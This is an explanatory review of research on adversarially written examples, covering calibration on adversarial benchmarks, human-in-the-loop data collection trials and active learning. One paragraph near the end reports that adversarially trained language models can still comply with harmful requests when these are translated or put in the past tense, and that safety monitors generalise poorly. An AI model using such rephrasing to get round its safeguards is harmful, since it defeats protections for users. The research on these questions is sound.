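Suppose writers submit posts that they think are allowed but the model flags as violations, and researchers keep only the posts that two other people also judge to be allowed.

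| People who say "allowed" | Model's probability of "violates" | Human disagreement (bits) | Gap between model and people (bits) | Chance of passing validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 25% |
| 50% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.33 | 25% |
| 95% | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 90% |
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.29 | 6.03 | 90% |

On the first post, the writer has "fooled" a model that matches people almost exactly, and validation will probably remove the post. But validation is just as likely to remove the second post, where the model is far too confident about a question that divides people evenly. Li and Michael warn that such filters might systematically leave out cases like the second.

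The last two posts have the same chance of passing, although the model is unsure about one and nearly certain about the other. Validation therefore removes mainly aleatoric uncertainty. It keeps cases where people agree but the model is unsure because it lacks knowledge. If a model is confident on a validated collection, validation may explain why few cases are ambiguous, but it can't explain why the model is unsure about so few of the cases people agree on.

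Li and Michael looked for the filter's effects in models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one model on about 943,000 ordinary sentence pairs, one on about 163,000 adversarial pairs, which people had written to fool a model, and one on both. They tested all three on 3,113 pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The three models were similarly accurate, but the one trained only on adversarial pairs was much more confident, and its uncertainty rose less as human disagreement increased. Adding the ordinary pairs removed the problem.

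This fits the idea that validation removed ambiguous pairs, but Li and Michael give other explanations. The adversarial collection is smaller and differs from the test pairs in other ways. Writers may also have avoided ambiguous pairs because they wanted to be sure of succeeding. An expert in an earlier study judged that about 5% of the published adversarial pairs could reasonably have more than one correct label, but nobody in either study compared this with the share among pairs that validators rejected.

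### How confident language models are on questions written to defeat them

In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) let question writers see GPT-3.5's confidence as they worked. Each of the 243 trivia questions has at least five sentences of clues, which start hard and get easier. After every sentence, the writer saw the model's best guess, its confidence, and whether that confidence was high enough for it to interrupt and answer. One question, whose answer is "three", originally had a clue about the number of characters in the name of a Chinese classic. GPT-3.5 got it right, so an editor rewrote the opening.

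Seventeen teams of trivia players then competed live against three other models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral-7b. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less than 50% accurate until at least 90% of the clues had been revealed. When the models had the right answer, they were confident enough to interrupt in less than 45% of cases, while people usually interrupted in more than half. The models were also typically more likely than people to interrupt with a wrong answer. A clue in one question about Alice Walker mentioned her trip to write about Zora Neale Hurston, and GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston".

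This pattern closely matches what the writers had been told to produce. They were asked to keep confidence in the correct answer low until the last two sentences and encouraged to include clues that led to confident wrong guesses. As in Beat the Machine, people could find confident errors when they were asked for them and could see the model's confidence. *GRACE* adds the finding that the questions also worked on models the writers had not seen.

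How overconfident the models look depends on how the researchers measured confidence. Llama 3.1 8B had an expected calibration error of 0.69 when they prompted it for its confidence and 0.40 when they computed confidence from token probabilities. For GPT-4o, the error was 0.22 with prompting and 0.35 with token probabilities.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) gives better evidence of what people find when they are not offered a bonus for confident errors. Academics and other experts competed for $500,000 in prizes by writing difficult questions with clear answers. A question went on to human review only if several leading models failed it. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts reached human review, and the final public set has 2,500 questions.

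The researchers then asked eight models for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Accuracy ranged from 2.7% to 13.4%, and calibration error from 73% to 89%. Calibration error here is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) warns that this measure is not very informative by itself, since a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. Combined with accuracy, though, it gives a rough idea of the confidence the models stated. GPT-4o was right 2.7% of the time with a calibration error of 89%, which implies an average stated confidence of roughly 82% to 92%.

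The experts' questions mostly led GPT-4o to give wrong answers with high self-reported confidence. But keeping only questions that models fail can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. If researchers keep only the 200 it missed, its accuracy on them is zero and its calibration error is 80%.

Selection of this kind probably doesn't account for the whole result. If a calibrated model's confidence were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, its average confidence on the questions it missed would be only 33%, far below GPT-4o's. Either the experts wrote questions on which GPT-4o was unusually confident, or its stated confidence is high on almost everything. To tell which, researchers would need its confidence on all the attempts, including those the models answered correctly.

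The questions alone don't determine a model's stated confidence, which varied widely among later models with similar scores. On the leaderboard in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), last updated that August, six models scored between 17.8% and 21.6%, but their calibration errors ranged from 34% to 72%.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) allows a rough comparison with questions that models usually get right. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score of 15 models, 0.103. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A score of 0.103 limits the calibration error, as Phan and colleagues measure it, to at most 32%. The same model's calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam was 46%, according to February 2026 figures in the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*. A model can therefore be fairly well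 calibrated on one set of questions and overconfident on another that people wrote to make models fail. The two sets also differ in subject and format, so the adversarial writing may not be the only cause.

Some of the confident "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key. According to the same entry, an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's team partially replicated the finding.

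Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share with wrong answer keys. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and the models were marked wrong on all of them, those 3,500 would make up 27% of the 13,000 that went to reviewers. The reviewers would have to catch nearly all of them, and a model that was confident and right would be counted as confidently wrong on any they missed.

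### How adversarial questions stop fooling models

An input that defeats one model may be easy for the next. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, tracked this with the AdvScore metric. They used item response theory to put people and ten models on a common scale, then calculated for each question

AdvScore = μ(1 + κ) / (1 + δ)

Here μ is a skilled person's chance of answering correctly minus a skilled model's, where "skilled" means above average for the group. κ measures how well the question separates strong from weak answerers. δ measures how much the most skilled people differ in their chance of answering correctly, which the researchers use as a sign of ambiguity. The score is positive if skilled people do better than skilled models.

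The researchers compared four sets. TrickMe contains trivia questions and FM2 contains claims to check, and people wrote both with a model in the loop. Bamboogle's questions require combining two facts, such as the capital of the second-largest US state. The researchers' own set, AdvQA, has 182 questions from a writing competition in spring 2023. On one of them, GPT-4 answered "Russia" when asked for the president of the country represented by the second letter in "BRICS".

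| Set | Skilled people's advantage over skilled models (μ) | Ambiguity (δ) | AdvScore in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | −0.21 |

TrickMe's score was the highest when the researchers used only models from 2020, but it fell sharply over the next four years. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022, so skilled models now do better on them than skilled people. AdvQA's score declined the least. *GRACE* reports a similar result for TrickMe: GPT-4 reached 80% accuracy after only 60% of the clues.

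The general decline is more convincing than the ranking of the sets. The only model in the 2020 comparison was a retrieval system, which finds relevant passages of text, so the early scores are weak evidence about language models. AdvQA was the newest set, and its creators also designed the metric.

The scores also depend on which people answered. Trivia experts supplied many of AdvQA's human answers, while Bamboogle's came from crowdworkers, one of whom replied "No idea" when asked who directed the highest-grossing film. The size of the human data is unclear because the abstract gives a total of 9,347 responses, but the main text reports 10,391 for Bamboogle alone.

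AdvScore penalizes ambiguity much less than validation does. δ can't be higher than 0.5, so even the most ambiguous question keeps at least two-thirds of its score, whereas a validator's veto removes the question. The AdvQA team therefore also had editors and players remove questions they considered ambiguous or unnatural.

Newer models also score higher on Humanity's Last Exam. The best score in Phan and colleagues' original results was 13.4%. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* with 55.5% on the text-only questions.

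A model can become more accurate and still be confident in its remaining errors. AdvScore can't distinguish these errors from ones the model is unsure about because it doesn't take confidence into account, as its creators acknowledge. In the February 2026 figures for Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 45.9% and a calibration error of 50%. A model with that accuracy would have almost exactly that calibration error if it stated 96% confidence on every question.

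## Controlled trials of training on examples written to fool a model

If people choose the cases that a model most needs to learn, training on those cases should also improve it on cases nobody chose. To test this, researchers have collected equal numbers of examples from people trying to fool a model and people writing without a model, then trained identical models on each set. If one set leads to better performance on new cases, its labels were more useful for training, whether or not the model had been unsure about them. The researchers recorded whether the model got each example wrong but did not report how confident it was.

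The main trials, from 2020 and 2021, used small models that were each trained for a single task, so they are better evidence about how people write examples than about what current language models would learn from them.

### Assigning people at random to fool a model or write freely

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 741 question writers to fool BERT, to fool ELECTRA, or to write freely without a model. The researchers had trained both of these early language models on the same 23,100 questions. Each writer read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions and highlighted the answers in the text. All writers earned $0.75 per passage, and those trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong.

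Each group wrote about 50,000 questions. From the passages on which someone had fooled BERT, the researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. Each passage contributed the same number of questions to all three sets. One set contained the questions that had fooled BERT, one a random sample of all attempts to fool it, and one a random sample of freely written questions. The researchers built three more sets in the same way for ELECTRA.

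Training on adversarial questions improved accuracy on other adversarial questions. RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, scored 6 to 10 points higher on three older adversarial test sets after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on freely written ones. The scores are exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer.

On 12 datasets from other sources, however, training on freely written questions usually gave better results than training on questions written to fool a model. BERT did significantly better on nine of them. The table shows RoBERTa's average exact-match score across all 12.

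| Questions used for training | Alone | Added to the original 23,100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 46.6 |
| Freely written | 43.9 | 47.7 |
| Random attempts to fool BERT | 42.6 | 47.0 |
| Successful attempts to fool BERT | 38.0 | 42.2 |

Adding the questions that fooled the model to the original data lowered RoBERTa's score by about four points. Adding randomly chosen attempts did little harm, and Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding.

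Differences between the two sets of questions may explain this result. Among 1,130 held-out questions in each set, 148 of the freely written ones began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. The researchers suggest that BERT was good at dates and people, so writers stopped asking about them. The questions that had fooled BERT therefore included few examples of an ordinary kind of question for a model to train on. Writers trying to fool BERT also asked more questions that required numerical reasoning. This may explain the main exception among the 12 datasets, DROP, on which RoBERTa scored 34.1 after training on questions that had fooled BERT and 24.4 after training on freely written ones. DROP's creators had also collected its questions with a model in the loop.

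Some of the questions that fooled the model probably had wrong answers, because keeping only the questions a model fails raises the share of faulty ones, as with Humanity's Last Exam. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers discarded a writer's work if at least 20% of those checked were invalid.

Questions that fool a model can also be odd. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe writing 100 questions against a stronger model. One of their strategies was to ask for the "full location" of a TV show's plot, because the model tended to give short answers. They considered many of their successful questions unnatural and probably unhelpful in real use. The three specialists also had different ideas about where the model would fail. When they rated how sure they were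 that each question would fool it, their ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with one another.

### Shared difficulty or one model's boundary

If a question fools BERT only because BERT's decision boundary happens to be slightly off, another model should often answer it correctly. RoBERTa was not used to collect the questions, so its scores can test this. After training on the original 23,100 questions, RoBERTa scored 73.5 on held-out questions of the same kind, 32.7 on the freely written ones and 7.3 on those that had fooled BERT. Most of the questions that fooled BERT therefore exposed a difficulty that the two models shared.

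That difficulty may still be specific to models like these. BERT and RoBERTa have similar designs and learned the task from the same questions, so they could have the same weaknesses. A wrong reference answer would also lower both models' scores.

Transfer from ELECTRA was weaker. RoBERTa scored 49.2 on questions that had fooled ELECTRA and 64.5 on the matching freely written questions. It is unclear why RoBERTa did so much better on these freely written questions than on those matched to BERT, since the same group wrote both sets. The passages differed, because each set covered only passages on which someone had fooled the model it was matched to.

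*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) tested how much a model's failures on such questions depend on a single training run. Workers wrote separate sets of questions that fooled BiDAF (an older, weaker model), BERT and RoBERTa. These are the adversarial test sets that Kaushik and colleagues used. The researchers then retrained each model ten times on the same data with different random seeds. By design, each original model had an exact-match score of zero on the questions that had fooled it. The retrained versions averaged 10.7 for BiDAF, 19.7 for BERT and 15.7 for RoBERTa.

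BERT's answers to some of the questions people found therefore depended on chance in training, a sign of epistemic uncertainty. But on average the retrained versions still missed about 80% of the questions people found. These errors were mostly stable, though a model can make the same mistake every time without being confident about it.

Some evidence points to errors specific to the model that people were trying to fool. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested 18 models on Adversarial NLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool a model. On the pairs written against RoBERTa, most models scored near chance, but RoBERTa itself scored markedly below chance. A model that was merely unsure would score near chance, so RoBERTa must have systematically preferred wrong answers. Phang and colleagues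 caution that they could examine only two models that people had tried to fool.

In *Beat the AI*, people writing questions to fool BiDAF found patterns that RoBERTa, a much stronger model, still needed to learn. After training on 10,000 questions that had fooled BiDAF, RoBERTa scored 39.9 on questions that had fooled RoBERTa, measured by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Training on questions that had fooled RoBERTa itself gave an only slightly higher score of 41.0, while training on 10,000 ordinary questions gave 22.1.

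BiDAF, however, could not learn to answer the kind of questions that had fooled it. After training on them, it scored 11.6 on new questions of the same kind, compared with 15.7 after training on ordinary questions. Examples that expose a model's weakness may therefore do little to fix it.

RoBERTa did worse on ordinary questions after training on questions that had fooled a model, and the drop was larger when the fooled model was stronger. Its F1 score on SQuAD, a standard set of freely written questions, fell from 82.8 with ordinary training data to 80.0, 75.1 and 72.1 with questions that had fooled BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa respectively. The drop disappeared when Bartolo and colleagues added each set of these questions to the full SQuAD training data. *Dynabench* (2021), which describes a platform for collecting such examples, recommends mixing them with ordinary data.

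### Twenty rounds against an improving model

Kaushik and colleagues collected all their questions in a single round against fixed models. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) ran 20 rounds. Workers read one of ten paragraphs and wrote statements that did or did not follow from it. One group wrote freely, one tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and one tried to fool a version that the researchers retrained after every round on all the examples the group had written so far.

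Each group wrote 11,000 statements. Three other people labelled each statement, and if they disagreed, two more people labelled it. The researchers kept a statement only if the first three agreed or four of the five did, which left about 7,000 per group.

The model trained on freely written examples was the most accurate for the first four rounds, but then lost its lead. After 20 rounds, the model trained on examples written to fool the updated version was 84.4% accurate on a test set that experts had written without a model. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on freely written examples, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. People were 93.2% accurate. Examples written to fool a model cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues still consider them the better value when a project collects many.

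The examples also helped ALBERT, a model that was not used when they were written. Its accuracy was 83.1% after training on freely written examples, 84.6% with those written against the fixed model and 85.8% with those written against the updated one. ALBERT made 16% fewer errors with the last set than with the freely written examples, so much, but not all, of the benefit transferred.

Wallace and colleagues' expert test set covered the same ten paragraphs as the training examples, so these results don't necessarily contradict those of Kaushik and colleagues. On two collections with other texts, all three groups' examples led to similar accuracy, no better than before this training. Neither trial therefore found a general benefit on material unlike the training data. Only Kaushik and colleagues found that performance on such material fell, possibly because Wallace and colleagues started from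 a model already trained on large collections of ordinary sentence pairs.

Updating the model explains only part of the difference. Examples written against the fixed model also led to significantly higher accuracy than free writing by the end, and that setup was closer to Kaushik and colleagues' design. The total number of examples does not explain the difference, since Kaushik and colleagues' matched sets were larger. But their sets had about three questions per passage, while Wallace and colleagues had about 700 statements per paragraph, and people writing freely may run out of ideas long before they reach 700. Writers facing the updated model used more varied words and longer, more complex sentences.

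More rounds do not guarantee further progress. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses an idealised version in which people can find a representative sample of all of a model's errors. If training normally leaves an error rate of ε, a majority vote of the models from three rounds can reduce it to about ε² times a constant. If ε is 5%, ε² is 0.25%. After that, progress can stall because later models can get earlier examples wrong. With 20 equally weighted batches, for example, a model can get one batch entirely wrong and still have an error rate of only 5% on the training data.

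Shirali and colleagues also show that when some labels are wrong, the process increasingly collects mislabelled cases. Wallace and colleagues' strict checks may have helped them avoid this. Their results are consistent with the theory, which shows only that progress can stall after three rounds.

### Trying to fool a model without succeeding

Another randomised trial found that training on adversarial questions did improve performance on other datasets. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, assigned workers at random to write freely or to try to fool a strong ELECTRA model, and collected 2,000 checked questions from each group. They trained new models on each set and tested them on datasets from the shared task Kaushik and colleagues had used. The average F1 score was 58.8 with adversarial questions and 52.0 with freely written ones.

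Yet only about 37 of the adversarial group's 2,000 questions (1.9%) had fooled the model, so the model must already have answered nearly all of the useful ones correctly. This fits Kaushik and colleagues' finding that random attempts made better training data than successful ones. People trying to fool a model may write more varied questions even when they fail.

It is unclear why training on examples written to fool a model worked better than training on freely written ones in this trial but not in Kaushik and colleagues'. This trial used a stronger model and fewer questions, and three people checked every question. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that adversarial data helps most when there is little training data, but in Wallace and colleagues' trial, freely written examples worked better at that stage.

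They also tested writing assistants, models that suggested questions for workers to accept, edit or reject. Some versions suggested questions that the question-answering model got wrong, while others suggested those it was least confident about. This allows a comparison of errors and uncertainty as starting points for human writers.

Suggestions based on errors led to a higher fooling rate than suggestions based on uncertainty in five of the six pairs of otherwise identical set-ups, and to an almost equal rate in the sixth. But neither kind was clearly the better source of training data. Models trained on the resulting questions did better on other datasets with error-based suggestions in three pairs, and with uncertainty-based suggestions in the other three. Workers could rewrite the suggestions, so the model may not have been uncertain about the final questions.

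The fooling rate poorly predicted how useful the examples were for training. One set-up raised the rate to 9.5%, about five times the rate without an assistant, but training on its examples gave an average score of 55.5 on other datasets, compared with 58.8 without an assistant.

In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), researchers used a small set of human-written adversarial questions to generate many more automatically. Adding the generated questions to the training data improved results on nine of 12 other datasets, and workers fooled the resulting model 8.8% of the time instead of 17.6%.

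### Preference and safety data

No one seems to have run a comparable trial on current language models, randomly assigning some people to write preference or safety examples that fool the model and others to write freely. The closest trial on preference data, described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), varied how people judged cases, not how they chose them. It tested reward models, which score other models' answers according to human preferences. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of answer pairs with different amounts of help. Giving them guidelines and information about each task improved the reward model by 1.1 points, and adding search engines and strong language models brought the improvement to 3.2 points.

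In *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) had annotators write examples to fool a German hate speech classifier over four rounds. They asked the annotators to write clear cases and avoid the grey area in the definition of hate speech. Training on all four rounds raised the classifier's score by 18 to 20 points on their own adversarial test set and on HateCheck, a separate suite of test cases, but slightly lowered its score on ordinary web comments. No comparison group wrote examples without a model, so the study cannot show whether the same number of freely written examples would have helped as much.

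Goldzycher and colleagues also trained the classifier on 800 examples from each round separately. In the third round, annotators had checked newspaper sentences that the classifier flagged as hateful, starting with those it was most confident about, and almost all were harmless. After adding 800 of these examples, the classifier recognised 66.5% of the direct threats in HateCheck, down from 93.6%. With examples from all four rounds, the figure returned to 93.6%. Correcting many confident false positives had made the classifier miss more real threats, which a more varied set of examples prevented.

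Recent work on language models mostly uses attacks generated by programs. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that training Llama 2-chat 7B on such attacks also made it safer against other kinds of attack, with a 0.5% loss in helpfulness. But *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) argues that current adversarial training generalises poorly. Models trained this way can still comply with a harmful request when it is translated or put in the past tense. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that training safety monitors on more diverse examples led to inconsistent gains on types of failure absent from the training data.

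Training on adversarial examples does not always cause the losses on ordinary tasks that Kaushik and colleagues found. *Loyal Agents* (2026) used automated adversarial training to teach Qwen3-4B to protect the interests of the person it represents. The model's scores did not fall on any of four unrelated benchmarks, and its score on grade-school mathematics rose from 88.9% to 92.6%. These figures come from a single training run.

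## What happens when the model chooses its own examples

The main training trials did not report how uncertain the model was about the examples people wrote. In active learning, an algorithm measures this uncertainty and uses it to choose which examples people label. If examples chosen this way make better training data than random ones, it matters more whether people's edge cases target what the model is uncertain about.

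### The active-learning loop

*On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (Margatina and Aletras, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which a team has a large pool of unlabelled examples and can afford to label only some of them.

1. People label a small starting set.
2. The team trains a model on all the labels collected so far.
3. The team tests the model on separate labelled examples, and stops if it is good enough or the money has run out.
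4. An algorithm scores every example left in the pool, for instance by entropy, and selects the highest-scoring batch.
5. People label the batch, and the team returns to step 2.

Researchers usually simulate human annotators by hiding the labels in an existing dataset and revealing each one when the algorithm selects its example. Even without new labeling, comparing five selection methods over ten rounds, five datasets and five random seeds means training 1,250 models, so researchers rarely tune each one. Simulations also assume that every example takes the same effort to label, although examples that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. Margatina and Aletras suspect that active learning could work better on real data than results on existing datasets suggest.

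The gain can be large when labels are scarce. In *Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification*, Levonian, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained a simple classifier to recognise book reviews in a sample of Amazon reviews, a quarter of which were about books. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of flagged reviews that are about books with the share of book reviews the classifier finds. After 200 labels, a typical run scored 0.91 with uncertainty sampling and 0.83 with random choice. Training on all 10,000 labels gave 0.93.

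However, the selected labels gave a poor estimate of the classifier's performance. On three of the four tasks, testing it on selected reviews held back from training underestimated its F1 by more than 0.1 after 200 labels. Reviews near the decision boundary are harder to classify than most, and a score on hand-picked edge cases can underestimate performance for the same reason.

### Searching for a class the model has never seen

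Uncertainty sampling does much worse when the target class is rare. Attenberg and Provost compared it with having people search for examples in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, a 2009 working paper revised in 2010. They used six collections of web pages and newsgroup posts in which the target class, such as adult content or pages about guns, made up about 0.5% to 5% of documents.

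In these experiments, the researchers used a program instead of a person to search for examples. It drew half of each batch at random from the rare class and half from everything else. The researchers then measured the chance that the classifier would score a random document from the rare class higher than a random document from outside it.

By this measure, simulated search improved the classifier much faster than uncertainty sampling, even though it did not select for difficult or borderline documents. Attenberg and Provost conclude that the main problem in such tasks is finding any examples of the rare class. On one collection, they varied how rare the class was. When it made up one document in 10,000, neither random choice nor uncertainty sampling could reliably find a single example in 10,000 labels. For random choice this is expected, since the chance of finding none is about 37%.

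Uncertainty sampling has the same problem. *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (Hartford, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, 2020) points out that standard classifiers cannot be uncertain about classes they have never observed. Its example is the word "bass", which in online text refers to music far more often than to the fish. A classifier that has seen only musical uses divides all its probability among the musical senses. It can be certain that a sentence about fishing is about music, in which case the algorithm won't select that sentence for labeling.

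A few examples of the class may not be enough either. In the newsgroup collection, where the target class was science, uncertainty sampling improved the classifier quickly and then stalled. Attenberg and Provost tracked where the classifier ranked individual science posts and found groups that it confidently placed outside the class. The algorithm reached these posts only after selecting many uninformative ones that the classifier was less certain about. They were unknown unknowns, the kind of error that the idealised search oracle described earlier is meant to find.

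Search usually costs more than labelling, so Attenberg and Provost also calculated the price at which it stops being worthwhile. In the newsgroup collection, the two methods gave about the same improvement for the money when finding one example cost as much as eight labels. In their experience with paid online workers, finding several hundred web pages from a rare class cost only about twice as much per page as labelling. The simulation charged the full search price even for documents outside the class. A team could instead assume that random documents are outside the class. Attenberg and Provost estimate that this would halve the cost of search, moving the break-even point to about 16 labels.

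When one search was counted as equal to eight labels, combining search with uncertainty sampling worked best. The program searched until more searching brought little improvement for the effort, then switched to uncertainty sampling to refine the boundary. Hartford and colleagues automated the search stage for word meanings. Their algorithm starts with one dictionary example sentence for each sense and selects similar sentences for labeling. It stops searching for a sense once there is good evidence that the sense is too rare to matter, and uses uncertainty sampling for the rest.

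Levonian and colleagues asked five data scientists what search queries they would use to find examples for each of four tasks, then ran those queries in a simulation until it had found two examples of the target class. Starting with these searches made little difference on the three tasks where at least a quarter of reviews belonged to the target class. It helped substantially with film and television reviews, which made up 6.5% of the total, but F1 reached a reasonable level only when uncertainty sampling followed the search.

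The data scientists' queries worked about as well as a program that always returned equal numbers of reviews from inside and outside the class, which is how Attenberg and Provost had simulated search. For film and television, the data scientists' queries sometimes worked better. These results make the earlier simulation more believable, although the queries "Rotten tomatoes" and "cinema" found no reviews in the class.

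So a team looking for a rare kind of violation should not worry much if its first examples are clear cases, because they mainly serve to show the model that the category exists.

### Uncertain examples that the model cannot learn

A model may also learn almost nothing from the label of an example it is uncertain about. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active learning methods on questions about photographs, using five models and four datasets. The methods included entropy, disagreement among versions of a model (BALD) and several ways of choosing varied examples. None reliably did better than random choice, and some did worse.

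To find out why, the researchers used dataset cartography, which tracks the probability a model gives to the correct answer during training. In one dataset, this probability stayed low for 25% to 30% of the questions. Many of these required reading text in the picture, such as "What is the word on the wall?", or using knowledge that the picture did not supply. Karamcheti and colleagues call such groups collective outliers. The models could not answer these questions and remained uncertain however many labels they received, so the algorithms kept selecting more of them.

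People would find many of these questions easy. Others, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds several things, have no single correct answer. Karamcheti and colleagues examined 100 hard-to-learn questions from each of two datasets and found that every one belonged to a group of this kind.

BALD is supposed to avoid cases where more data would not help, but it selected these questions too, because the versions disagreed about them even though none could learn to answer them. So whether an example can reduce a model's uncertainty depends on the model's abilities as well as the data.

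When the researchers removed the hardest-to-learn half of the pool, active learning became up to two or three times as efficient as random choice. Removing a quarter helped less, and removing a tenth helped even less. This explains the failure but isn't a practical fix, because drawing the map requires labels for the whole pool. However, a person who reads a few dozen of the selected questions might notice that many depend on reading text, and exclude that category.

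Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023), in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, found a similar problem when models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their pool combined the datasets SNLI, WANLI and ANLI. People wrote the ANLI examples to fool a model. The researchers started with 500 labels and added 500 in each of seven rounds. They then repeated the experiment after removing the hardest-to-learn 25% of each dataset. The table shows the final accuracy, including on MNLI, a dataset that was not in the pool.

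| Test set | Full pool: random | Full pool: entropy | Full pool: BALD | Hardest removed: random | Hardest removed: entropy | Hardest removed: BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.3 | 84.3 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 86.3 |
| ANLI | 37.9 | 38.4 | 36.1 | 37.8 | 38.6 | 36.9 |
| WANLI | 67.2 | 66.3 | 65.9 | 67.7 | 67.4 | 68.4 |
| MNLI | 74.4 | 75.6 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 77.8 | 75.8 |

Snijders and colleagues say that the uncertainty-based methods recovered and even did better than random choice. Entropy's lead over random choice on MNLI grew from 1.2 points to 3.6, but entropy still did slightly worse than random choice on WANLI, as did BALD on ANLI. Each figure is an average of five runs, and most of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

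In their other tests, a model trained on 4,000 examples from the two hardest groups scored 33.6% on SNLI, about the same as guessing among three answers. Training on easy and medium examples gave 86.0%. But some difficulty helped on ANLI, whose questions were written to fool a model. Accuracy was 39.1% after training on medium and hard examples, compared with 36.9% after training on easy and medium ones.

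The least learnable examples also differed between datasets. In SNLI and WANLI, they often had wrong labels or no clear answer. These faults were less common in ANLI, where Snijders and colleagues suggest that the difficulty came from reasoning about dates or finding facts in long passages. People who try to fool a model may therefore produce hard examples that are worth keeping, while an algorithm that looks for hard examples in ordinary data will often select mislabeled or ambiguous ones.

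The same study is rare in measuring a model's uncertainty on adversarial examples. Average entropy on a random sample was 0.08 for ANLI and 0.05 for SNLI, both very low for a task with three possible answers. But the models had already trained on these examples, so their entropy was probably much higher the first time they processed them.

### When the next model inherits the examples

Teams often keep their labeled examples after replacing the model that selected them. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested whether those examples remain useful for the new model. They had a support vector machine, a convolutional neural network and a recurrent neural network each choose training examples for text classification based on uncertainty. They then trained all three kinds of classifier on the examples each had chosen.

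The experiments covered four text collections and two labelling budgets, giving 24 results for models trained on examples they chose themselves and 48 for models trained on examples another model chose. The table shows how often accuracy was higher or lower than it was with the same number of random examples.

| Which model chose the examples? | Better than random | Same | Worse than random | Average difference |
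|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | 17 | 1 | 6 | +0.3 points |
| A different model | 20 | 1 | 27 | −0.3 points |

The average benefit was small, and it disappeared when one model was trained on examples another had chosen. The recurrent network fared worst. In 14 of its 16 such cases, it did worse than with random examples. Many of the differences were under a point, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any one result.

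In a second task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in text, models trained on examples chosen by another model did better than models trained on random examples in seven of eight comparisons and equally well in the eighth. Lowell and colleagues therefore show that the benefit can, but does not always, vanish when the chosen examples are used to train a different model.

This weakens the argument for hand-picking examples near one model's decision boundary. A moderation team may use the same edge cases for several versions of a classifier. If the boundary moves with each version, cases near the old boundary become ordinary examples, and a team that wants to target uncertainty has to measure it again for the new version.

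### Wrong labels near the boundary

Cases near a decision boundary may also be the ones people label wrongly. Uy (2026) simulated this in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* with three datasets, on breast tumours, banknotes and telescope signals. A simple classifier started with 20 correct labels and requested five more at a time until it had 120. Uy compared uncertainty sampling with random choice in 100 paired runs for each condition.

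With correct labels, uncertainty sampling raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points over random choice, averaged across all labelling budgets. Accuracy here weights both classes equally. In a longer run on the tumour data, the advantage peaked at 2.5 points with 35 labels and fell to 0.3 with 400.

Uy then added errors at average rates of up to 30%. In one version every label had the same chance of being wrong. In the other, the chance rose with difficulty:

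q = ρ + γ(d − d̄)

Here ρ is the average error rate, d is the difficulty of the example from 0 to 1, and d̄ is the average difficulty. The number γ controls how quickly errors increase with difficulty, and Uy set it so that no label had more than a 45% chance of being wrong. If the average error rate is 15% and the average difficulty is 0.2, the simulated annotator gets about 8% of the easiest cases wrong and 42% of the hardest.

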